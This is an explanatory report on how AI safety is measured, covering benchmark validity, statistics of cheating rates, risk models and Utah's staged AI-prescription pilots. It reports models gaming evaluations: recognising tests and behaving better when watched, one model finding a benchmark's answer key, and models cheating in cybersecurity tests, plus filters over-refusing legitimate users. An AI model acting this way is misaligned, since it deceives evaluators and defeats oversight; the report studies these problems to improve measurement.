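Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) checked the construct validity of HELM Safety, a leaderboard that averages five safety benchmarks into one score. Four of the five could plausibly measure how reliably a model refuses dangerous requests. On three of those four, models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average, and almost every model passed almost every item. Researchers call such a test saturated because its scores barely differ between models.

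The fourth benchmark, HarmBench, still distinguished between the 81 models, but a single scale did not capture their differences. The researchers fitted statistical models to part of the results and used them to predict the rest. The best statistical model with one underlying tendency to refuse had a prediction error of 0.322. One with separate tendencies for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text had an error of 0.258.

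A single score can hide a large difference in danger. HarmBench has 400 prompts, of which 100 ask for copyrighted text. A model that reproduces every protected text but refuses everything else would score 75%. So would a model that refuses all the copyright prompts but gives harmful help on 100 of the other 300, which cover subjects such as cybercrime and chemical weapons.

Benchmarks with the same label can also rank models differently on safety. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the property each was meant to test. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlation between the rankings from two benchmarks in the same group was often close to zero or negative. Sharing a scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by an AI judge, predicted agreement between two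 benchmarks' rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a property.

One example is BBQ, often the only bias benchmark that companies report with a commercial release. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. A company that improved its model's reasoning could therefore see its BBQ score rise and sincerely report that the model had become less biased.

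Desai and colleagues warn that weak agreement doesn't prove a benchmark is bad, because a word like "bias" may cover several different properties. They also found one relationship that they expected, which was that models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no such relationship in a narrower group of open models.

A scoring rule can undermine a test even when the items are good. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, where a model has to recognise unsafe behaviour. A baseline that answered "unsafe" every time beat five of the models. The paper advises against reporting F1, a common accuracy score, on its own, because F1 gives no credit for correctly clearing safe cases. A table counting right and wrong answers separately for safe and unsafe cases would have shown that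 the baseline got every safe case wrong.

### Does the test resemble real use?

According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed, 143 in all, use a single isolated exchange with the model. Such a test would miss an attacker who splits a harmful task into many harmless-looking requests, or an agent that behaves well for an hour and then deletes the wrong files.

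Researchers also tend to use whatever test material is easy to obtain. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks with a team of 29 experts and found that 27% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, as summarised in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). If test writers collect dangerous questions from a public forum, the score measures how a model handles that forum's questions, but a model used in a hospital or a bank may receive very different ones.

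Even with realistic questions, the tested system may differ from the one on sale. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's public models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that each company gave the other special access with relaxed filters. Relaxing the filters makes sense for studying a model's own tendencies, but the results are a poor guide to how often a customer would get a harmful answer. Filters can change that rate greatly. Anthropic's early classifiers stopped most jailbreaks without changing the underlying model. Tools can also affect the results. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic admitted that its setup might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, especially on tasks with external tools.

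The opposite mistake is to test a system with filters that some users don't have. For example, a test of Claude with its biological-weapons classifiers on would have overstated the protection on the contractor traffic that those classifiers didn't cover.

### When a model recognises the test

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

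These scores probably overstate how often a model notices a test in practice, because the researchers asked directly. They also depend on which real sessions the researchers used. All the judges gave their highest realism ratings to sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5, and which model wrote a session explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings.

Developers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks that it may be in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that Anthropic found such remarks in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment test of Claude Opus 4.7. That is a minimum for how often the model recognised the test, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

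Recognizing a test distorts a model's score only if the model then behaves differently, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which recognition had little effect on open-weight reasoning models and another in which it made the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refuse more. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic adjusted the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress remarks about testing, the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios. The effect seems to depend on the model and the test, so a developer has to measure it each time.

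A safety measurement can mislead if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks and 10% of tests it doesn't recognise, but never in tests it does recognise. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in 2% of all tests. If further training raises recognition to 90%, the measured rate falls to 1%. The developer could then report that misbehaviour had halved, even though the rate in real tasks was still 10%.

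Training can produce this kind of improvement. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, researchers trained models on artificial documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks, but wrote nothing to suggest that they had recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) likewise warns that knowledge of evaluations picked up in training may make models safer in tests. A developer could cause this by accident, because the internet contains many papers and blog posts about AI evaluations. *The Evaluation Differential* raises a similar doubt about OpenAI's training against scheming, which reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. That awareness might account for part of the improvement.

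A model that recognises a test can also get an inflated ability score. While taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which benchmark it was on and found the answer key. Sometimes an evaluator cannot honestly give a score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

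### When the grader is wrong

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports how often models tried to cheat in AISI's own cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules. An AI monitor read each model's reasoning and actions and flagged attempts to cheat. Every model sometimes tried to cheat. AISI presents the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. Asking the models could not replace the monitor, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

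Graders make errors in both directions, as the two AI judges in the refusal audit showed when they disagreed tenfold about one model. The effect on a cheating rate is:

measured rate = true rate × share of cheating caught + (1 − true rate) × share of honest runs wrongly flagged

The less often a model cheats, the more its measured cheating rate depends on the grader's false alarms. Suppose a grader catches 80% of cheating and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest runs. A model that cheats 4.5% of the time will appear to cheat 4.1% of the time, which is close to the true rate. A model that cheats 0.4% of the time will appear to cheat about 0.8% of the time, and most of the flags will be wrong.

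### How much of a difference is chance?

If a model cheats in a share p of n independent runs, the standard error of that share is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The true rate usually lies within about two standard errors of the measured one. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. The standard error is √(0.141 × 0.859/475), about 1.6 percentage points, so a reasonable range is 11% to 17%. Readers often have to calculate this range themselves. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that only 16% of the 445 reviewed papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

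The formula assumes that each run supplies new information, and repeated runs of one scenario mostly don't. Imagine a scenario where somebody has left the answers in an open file, and a model that always copies from open files. Running the scenario 40 times produces 40 cheats, but a reader learns little more from the fortieth than from the first, and learns almost nothing about scenarios without such a file. Statisticians call these runs clustered. To estimate how a model would behave in other, similar scenarios, it is better to work out the cheating rate in each scenario and then measure how much those rates vary:

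standard error = s/√k

Here k is the number of scenarios and s is the standard deviation of their cheating rates. More runs improve the estimate for each scenario, but only more scenarios can show whether the result holds in other scenarios. Desai and colleagues had a similar problem with models, since those from one family tend to get similar scores, so they estimated uncertainty by resampling whole families.

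### Can Astra be ranked above Fable?

Gray Swan must have run at least some scenarios more than once, because with one run each, the lowest possible rate above zero would be 1 in 25, or 4%. TechRadar and iAfrica give neither the number of runs nor a margin of error. If each scenario ran 40 times, for example, Astra cheated in 8 of 1,000 runs and Fable in 41. The table shows how the evidence for a real difference depends on which scenarios those cheats occurred in. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.

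| Where the cheating occurred | Standard error for Astra (points) | Standard error for Fable (points) | Gap of 3.3 points, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs were independent | 0.3 | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| Fable cheated in five scenarios, Astra in four | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Fable cheated almost entirely in one scenario, Astra only in another | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.8 |

Researchers commonly want a gap of about two standard errors before they rule out chance. The gap in the first row is well above that, the second is borderline and the third is too small. In the third row, Fable cheats every time in one scenario and only once across the other 24. If Gray Swan had happened to leave that one scenario out, Fable's rate would have been about 0.1% and Astra would have ranked below it.

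The most useful missing information is therefore each model's result on each scenario. Readers could then compare the two models scenario by scenario, which would also remove the effect of some scenarios being more tempting than others. Astra would have a convincing lead if it cheated less than the other model in most of the scenarios where either one cheated.

A reader would also need to know the following before ranking the two with confidence:

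- The effort level and tools that each model had. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found that models exploited flaws slightly more often when they reasoned for longer, and that the size of the effect varied by model.
- How often the grader missed cheating or flagged honest work, for each model separately. If there were no false alarms, the grader would have to catch Fable's cheating about five times as reliably as Astra's to explain the whole gap. That is unlikely, but an earlier version of Astra was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, so somebody should check.
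- Whether either model recognised the scenarios as tests, and whether that changed its behaviour.
- How Gray Swan chose the scenarios, and whether a developer could have trained on similar ones.

None of this casts much doubt on Gemini 3.8 Flash's position, because even a rough test can distinguish a model that cheats most of the time from one that rarely does. Gemini's rate is almost 59 points above Fable's, and the standard error of Gemini's rate would be about 10 points even if it always cheated in some scenarios and never in the others.

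Three other OpenAI models also finished ahead of Fable, which is some further evidence for Astra. But models from one company share much of their training, so four good results from the same company are weaker evidence than four from unrelated models.

Other tests of cheating give very different rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, on which Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time, compared with 4.1% on Gray Swan's test. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the second-lowest rate on CheatBench, 39%, so any OpenAI model in that ranking must have cheated at least as often. GPT-6.2 Astra came out later and may cheat less often. On a third test, *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, rates for 13 older models ran from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1. A cheating rate describes a model in a particular set of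 situations, so an agent that cheated 0.8% of the time in Gray Swan's scenarios won't necessarily cheat at the same rate in an office.

### Why system cards are hard to compare

Gray Swan at least gives every model the same test, while developers often run different tests for their own system cards. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, found this when they tried to fit the useful parts of 22 of these cards and related documents, about 476,000 words in total, onto something the size of a Pokémon card. They also found that when two companies report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools, subsets of tasks or levels of reasoning effort.

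A model's score can change without any change in the model. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, found that some models were looking up benchmark answers online, and blocking the website that hosted many of the answers cut performance by about 15%, according to NIST. If two developers test equally capable models and only one blocks the site, the other's model will seem better.

Even the layout of a question can affect the result. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with HELM's on 14 shared benchmarks. The rankings agreed well on ten of them, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the average was only 0.25 on the other four, probably because HELM showed the models worked examples first, which affected how they formatted their answers. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both sets of results, but a reader comparing two system cards could not spot this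 kind of cause unless both cards gave the prompts.

When a test becomes saturated, with most models scoring near 100%, developers sensibly move to a harder one, but readers can then no longer compare the new model with the old one. A developer could solve this by running both tests on both models for one generation. For example, an old model might score 96% on the old test and 40% on the new one, while its successor scores 97% and 65%. The old test alone suggests almost no progress, and the new model's 65% is hard to interpret without the old model's 40%.

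### What current guidance would make visible

The US government's work on cheating in evaluations comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In CAISI's post on the subject, Hamin and Edelman explain that agents can use their tools to cheat on the tests meant to measure them. Besides the Scale AI case, the post describes agents that had to fix software bugs and found the later, corrected code in the project's history. It also describes researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who built impossible versions of common benchmarks. The idea is clever because nobody can solve these tasks honestly, so a grader can count every pass as cheating with very little judgement.

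Evaluators who followed these examples would show how much of a capability score came from shortcuts. They still wouldn't know whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or whether the tasks resemble real work. CAISI evaluates models and tries to improve how others do so, but its advice doesn't oblige developers to publish anything.

Researchers also disagree about whether cheating increases with capability, which matters for forecasting. On the impossible benchmarks, more capable models generally cheated more. AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks that a developer's training methods have a large influence. If AISI is right, developers can reduce cheating by changing how they train models, and readers can infer little about a model's successor from that model's high cheating rate.

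AISI staff read transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes, to make sure that cheating hasn't inflated the score. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading transcripts should reveal many errors that an automatic grader misses, but AISI can only say that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheat succeeded. It also takes time, and AISI worries that faster releases will leave evaluators too little time for careful checks.

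AISI researchers also helped to write *EvalDetectBench*, which addresses the fourth assumption on the list. Its method measures how easily models recognise a benchmark as a test, and it works with any test built for Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software. Li and colleagues recommend reporting this measurement alongside the benchmark's results. If two safety tests both show 1% misbehaviour, but models recognise the first almost every time and can't tell the second from real use, the second result deserves much more weight. The recognition score doesn't measure whether a model acted on what it noticed, and the method assumes that the model answers honestly when asked. AISI researchers have used similar questions in alignment evaluations before a model's release. A developer could easily do the same, since the method needs only ordinary access to the model.

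Reporting standards deal with missing detail. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, runs Every Eval Ever, a project that Desai and colleagues cite as a step towards a shared collection of testing conditions and item-level scores, which are the results on each question or scenario. A reader needs item-level scores to rank Astra and Fable. HELM already publishes them, which allowed Stewart and colleagues to discover that HarmBench measures a mix of several tendencies. Desai and colleagues have also released theirs, which took about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips to produce. If developers contributed the results they already have, other researchers could do the same analysis with much less computing.

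A shared format would not fix a bad test or show which filters customers encounter. Publishing the questions could also make it easier to tune models to the test. Developers and evaluators can avoid most of that risk by publishing the scores for each question under a code number, without the question's text. Outsiders could then calculate clustered standard errors, but they could not check the quality of the questions.

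Readers without statistical training can still catch some exaggerated claims. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest that policymakers ask what somebody is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. A test for cheating on tasks can support the claim "Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs on 25 scenarios" but not "Astra is the most honest model", because cheating on tasks is only one kind of dishonesty.

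### The case for new measurement tools

In *Flying blind into the AI age* (September 2026), Osborne and Barez argued that better tools are urgently needed to measure the safety of advanced AI. The UK's National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the country's measurement standards, makes the related argument in *Getting the Measure of AI* (2026) that measurement science should have a central role in making AI trustworthy, as it did in aviation and pharmaceuticals.

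The evidence on test recognition and saturation supports the case for better tests. More reporting will not make a saturated test informative, or reveal how a model behaves when it doesn't recognize a situation as a test. But several problems with current scores can be fixed without new science. Gray Swan could publish results for each scenario now, and a developer could state its effort settings in one line. It would be a mistake to delay these simple improvements while better tests are being developed.

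*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, is more sceptical of the whole approach. It argues that oversight built on measurement has a structural weakness, because the tests belong to the same ecosystem as the models and help to shape them. A model can learn to look safer from a published safety test. The essay favours basing governance on learning and inquiry instead.

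This objection is powerful against a fixed, public test that developers can train on for years, but weaker against tests that change. An evaluator could write new scenarios for each generation of models and keep a few old ones secret, so that readers can still follow progress over time. Developers would find it hard to train for scenarios they had never seen, but outsiders would have to rely on the evaluator's description of the secret ones.

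## How can benefits and harms in real use be measured?

Even a well-designed test measures a model's behaviour only in conditions that an evaluator has set up. A developer's claim that a model's benefits justify its risks depends on what happens once people use the model, and on what would have happened otherwise. If a new model gives someone good medical advice, the benefit is only how much better, cheaper or quicker that advice is than what the person would have found without it.

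### Release now, later or with tighter limits

Suppose a company can release a new model now, release it now with tighter limits, or keep selling its old model for two more months while it improves the safeguards. The table gives invented figures for those two months.

| Option | Hours of work saved | Serious misuse cases | Extra hours saved, compared with waiting | Extra misuse cases, compared with waiting |
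|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10.0 million | 60 | 1.0 million | 10 |
| Release now with tighter limits | 9.8 million | 53 | 0.8 million | 3 |
| Wait two months | 9.0 million | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The benefit of releasing the new model now is 1 million hours, because it would save 10 million hours and the old model would have saved 9 million of them. After the release, the company could still truthfully announce that its model had saved 10 million hours.

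Judging by total usage can also lead to the wrong choice. Ten million hours for 60 misuse cases is about 167,000 hours per case, which looks favorable. But for someone who thinks one misuse case is as bad as losing 50,000 saved hours, immediate release has a net benefit of 500,000 hours over waiting, while release with tighter limits has a net benefit of 650,000. Tighter limits are then the better choice, even though they reduce total usage and total benefits.

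Benefits and harms also need to be measured against the same alternative. If a company counts every hour its model saves, but only the misuse that rival models could not have enabled, it is measuring benefits against a world without AI and harms against a world where rival models are available. Anthropic's risk-benefit determination has a related problem, because the company weighs its overall value rather than the value of a particular release.

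### Where the evidence comes from

| Evidence | What it measures | What it tends to miss | Who can obtain the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage statistics | What people ask a model to do, and how often | People who use other services; whether the answers helped | The company; outsiders see the totals it publishes |
| Controlled trials | How much access to AI changes performance on a task | People who don't volunteer, including real attackers | The researchers, who usually publish their results |
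| Incident reports | Harm that somebody noticed, linked to AI and reported | Harm that nobody noticed or traced to AI | The company and officials; the public may get summaries |
| Threat intelligence reports | How attackers that the company caught were using its models | Attackers who escaped detection or used other models | The company, and authorities or partners it chooses to tell |

A company can study usage without having its staff read customers' conversations. Typically, a model summarises each conversation without personal details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size. The minimum protects privacy but also hides rare uses, and dangerous attackers are likely to be rare. Usage statistics might show that more nurses are using a model, but not whether their patients recover sooner. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for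 General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic's Economic Index as an example of research that tracks how AI's benefits and harms are distributed. Raman and colleagues want companies to disclose whom they serve, or at least to release enough information for outside researchers to study this.

### Two trials, one of benefit and one of harm

A randomised trial comes closest to measuring what would have happened without AI, because chance decides who gets it. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, a random draw determined whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

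Models have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is weak evidence about current ones. The gap between belief and measurement still matters because companies often rely on staff estimates, such as the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's employees reported with Mythos Preview. Trials like this are also getting harder to run. When METR tried to repeat the experiment, some programmers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so the results probably left out some of the work where AI helped most.

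The best evidence on harm comes from a laboratory study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with work that could be misused. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

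Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. With so few successes, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have cut that chance by about a quarter, more than doubled it, or had an effect somewhere in between. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

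Results on computer-based tasks were very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that they beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. A company that relied on this kind of test could greatly overestimate how much its model helps people in a laboratory. The same improvement is a benefit when the novice is a student, so one trial can help measure both benefits and harms.

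Researchers can't safely rehearse some attacks, so they ask experts to judge plans for them. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts plan simulated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, some using only a search engine and others using an AI model. Experts who didn't know which group had written a plan then estimated the probability that each step would succeed. The study confirmed a material improvement from AI only for radiological attacks. This method covers more dangers than a laboratory trial can, but it relies on experts' estimates rather than observed successes and failures.

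All three harm studies compare AI with no AI, so they don't measure the marginal risk of releasing one more model. *Beam Model Technical Report* uses a more suitable baseline. It compares the biological risk from Beam, an open-weight model made by the company Reflection, with the risk from Kimi K3, which was already available.

### What incidents and caught attackers reveal

A low incident count is hard to interpret without knowing how closely people supervised the AI. Utah has let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. About three months after the start, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request at that stage, so the record covers the AI and the practitioner working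 together and doesn't show how safe the AI would be alone.

Threat intelligence reports contain much more detail about individual attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

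Anthropic tries to estimate how much more harm attackers did with AI than they would have done without it, but it can observe only the attack that took place. The report also describes an espionage operation that public reporting links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian group that was breaking into government systems long before Claude existed. AI made the group faster by automatically rebuilding its malware whenever security software detected it, but some of the spying would surely have happened without AI.

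The report is also a poor guide to how common misuse is, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they aren't typical. Only one case, of illicit distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. Anthropic notes that these models have strong safeguards against cyberattacks, which may partly explain the low count. But Fable was generally available for only about two of the nine months and Mythos only to selected users, so the count would probably have been low even with weaker safeguards.

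A larger dataset has a similar bias. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations, so the dataset leaves out attackers who know how to avoid those methods. Better detection may also increase the number of bans while misuse is falling.

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) explain in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that Anthropic publishes these reports to help governments, security teams and other developers recognise similar threats. Unusual cases are still useful for that. A company could also describe a random sample of the accounts it flags, to help readers judge how common misuse is.

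### Putting the estimates into a risk model

A quantitative risk model combines such evidence into an estimate of the extra harm from a release:

extra expected harm = (A₁ × S₁ × H₁) − (A₀ × S₀ × H₀)

A is the probability that somebody attempts an attack, S is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and H is the harm if it does. The first set of figures applies when the attacker can use the model, and the second applies when they can't.

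In this invented example, a company can release a model now or wait two months for a better filter. It will add the filter in two months either way, so the options differ only until then. The company makes these estimates:

- Users gain $150 million more if it releases the model now.
- There is a 2% chance that a group of novices attempts a biological attack during the two months, whichever option the company chooses.
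- Without the model, an attempt has a 5% chance of success.
- A successful attack does $200 billion of harm.

The expected harm without the model is 0.02 × 0.05 × $200 billion, or $200 million. The company doesn't know how much the model would multiply the chance of success, so it uses the range that Hong and colleagues found in the laboratory.

| Multiplier | Expected harm with the model | Extra expected harm | Extra benefit minus extra harm | Better option |
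|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | $148 million | −$52 million | $202 million | Release now |
| 1.42 | $284 million | $84 million | $66 million | Release now |
| 2.62 | $524 million | $324 million | −$174 million | Wait |

The answer changes at a multiplier of 1.75, which is well inside the range. Two people who agree on everything else in the table, including the benefits, the danger and the value of avoiding it, could still disagree about the release because they interpret one trial differently.

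The borrowed range may also be wrong for this decision. The real multiplier could be smaller, because the attackers might already have other AI models, or larger, because models have improved since mid-2025. An attack also takes several steps. If the model multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent steps, the overall multiplier would be about 2.9 and the company should wait.

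Better trials could narrow the range for the multiplier, but they can't measure how likely someone is to attempt an attack. If that probability were 4% instead of 2%, the extra expected harm at a multiplier of 1.42 would be $168 million, and waiting would again be better. The model could also raise that probability by convincing novices that they might succeed.

### Can anyone add these things up honestly?

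Millions of people saving a few minutes each and thousands of people dying in an attack may be too different to measure honestly in dollars or any other common unit. The dead may never have used the model, and nobody can compensate them. The company that puts a price on their lives also profits from the release. Nobody can check the 2% estimate against experience either, because the attack may never have happened before.

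But the company still has to choose, and it can disclose the value judgement behind its choice without putting a price on lives. In the example, releasing now raises the chance of a successful attack by about 1 in 2,400 if the multiplier is 1.42, and by about 1 in 600 if it is 2.62. The company could publish both figures beside the $150 million of benefits and state how much weight it gave to a catastrophe. Readers could then judge the trade-off unacceptable without having to accept the company's weights.

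Published ranges and stated weights help people find out whether they disagree about the odds, which more evidence might resolve, or about how much a small chance of catastrophe matters. They won't settle every argument, especially when a range is as wide as Anthropic's for new biological weapons.

### Utah's acne pilot

A company can release a system in stages and relax its controls as evidence comes in, instead of estimating everything in advance. Utah is trying this with a much narrower system than a frontier model. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes creams and gels for mild to moderate acne. The AI examines photographs of an adult patient's face and some medical information, then chooses from a short list of treatments.

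In a Utah pilot of AI-issued prescriptions, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For patients 101 to 500, the AI issues prescriptions first and physicians review all of them afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that these checks are weekly, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports monthly checks of at least 10%. Each later stage saves physicians' time but makes it more likely that a mistake reaches a patient.

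To move to the next stage, the AI must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). It also must not miss any "hard stop", a case where the patient doesn't qualify for the drug and a physician has to step in.

Even a perfect record in the first stage would leave a lot of doubt. If the AI makes errors independently at a true rate p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is:

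chance of no errors = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the true error rate is 3%, 100 consecutive cases will contain no errors about 5% of the time. So 100 cases without an error can't rule out a rate near 3% by the usual 95% standard. After n cases without an error, the highest rate that can't be ruled out is about 3/n, which is 0.6% for 500 cases. At that rate, a service with 100,000 patients would still make about 600 errors. The calculation holds only if the physicians notice every error, later patients resemble the early ones, and the company doesn't change the software.

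Agreement with physicians is an imperfect measure of whether the AI is right. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that clinicians in the Doctronic pilot agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Two good dermatologists might choose different creams, so some of the AI's disagreements will be harmless. An AI that copied a mistake common among physicians would be scored as correct. The 95% threshold is also fairly loose, because 95 agreements in 100 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 89% to 98%. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that Utah set higher thresholds for another company's AI, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, of 98% over the first 250 requests and 99% over the next 1,000.

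Once physicians check only a sample, they will take longer to find a problem. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, one in 200 is wrong, and physicians check 10%. After seven weeks, the AI would have made about seven errors, and physicians would have about an even chance of having seen any of them. Nolla must also report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. That should help catch bad reactions, but a patient whose cream doesn't work may never complain.

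The pilot will provide less evidence about benefits. Nolla's monthly reports to the state cover the number of patients and any outcomes it has observed, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The number of patients doesn't measure benefit. The app costs about $5 a month and a dermatologist visit typically costs $150 to $300, HealthDay reports, but patients save the difference only if they would otherwise have made the visit. Others might have bought something at a pharmacy or left the acne alone. The Doctronic pilot had a similar gap. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later stages and had no robust evidence of benefit after three months. If more people apply to a future pilot than its first stage can take, Utah could choose among them by lottery and follow those who have to wait.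 Their outcomes would show what happens without the AI.

Staged release works well for acne creams because the likely side effects, such as redness and peeling, are visible and mild. It is much less informative about catastrophes. By the same 3/n rule, a developer would need about three million independent uses without a disaster to rule out a rate above one in a million. A frontier developer could use an early stage to measure how often its filters block nurses or its agents delete the wrong files, but it would still have to estimate the worst risks using a risk model with uncertain inputs.

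## Who should see the evidence, and who can check it?

A company that wants to explain a trade-off has to decide who gets which facts. A nurse whose question Claude has just refused needs to know that a filter stopped her and how to get an answer, but the figures in a risk model won't help her. An official deciding whether to make such filters compulsory needs error rates from every company. Some evidence, such as the details of an unfixed weakness in a safeguard, should reach only a few people. Everyone else needs some way to trust the facts they can't see.

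### Different readers make different decisions

Allison-Hope and Wallace, who both spent decades on corporate reporting about subjects such as climate change and human rights, want AI companies to adopt materiality, a test from financial reporting. A fact is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it would likely influence the decisions of a report's main readers. The table applies the test to the stricter cybersecurity filter that Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5 in July 2026.

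| Reader | Decision | Facts that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Whether to rely on the model for a task | Whether the filter has sent the request to a weaker model |
| Business customer | Whether to build a product on the model | The share of requests in its own field that the filter blocks |
| Investor | Whether to buy or keep the company's shares | How many customers the filter drives away, and who on the board is responsible for risk |
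| Regulator or legislator | Whether to require or forbid such filters | Both error rates for every company, and the options each one rejected |
| Safety researcher | Which weaknesses to study | Test prompts, methods and results for each item |

An accurate figure can fail this test. For example, a low block rate across all traffic is almost no help to a security firm deciding whether to buy, and may mislead it.

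Allison-Hope and Wallace think that benchmark results mean little to investors or policymakers, who mostly need to know the real risks, the company's strategy and who is accountable for it. That seems right for a score on a coding test, but a legislator considering a rule about filters needs the error rates as much as a researcher does. Their test also leaves the company to judge what its readers care about. Anthropic disclosed the hidden limit on AI development work on page 13 of a system card, but many of its customers turned out to care a great deal about it.

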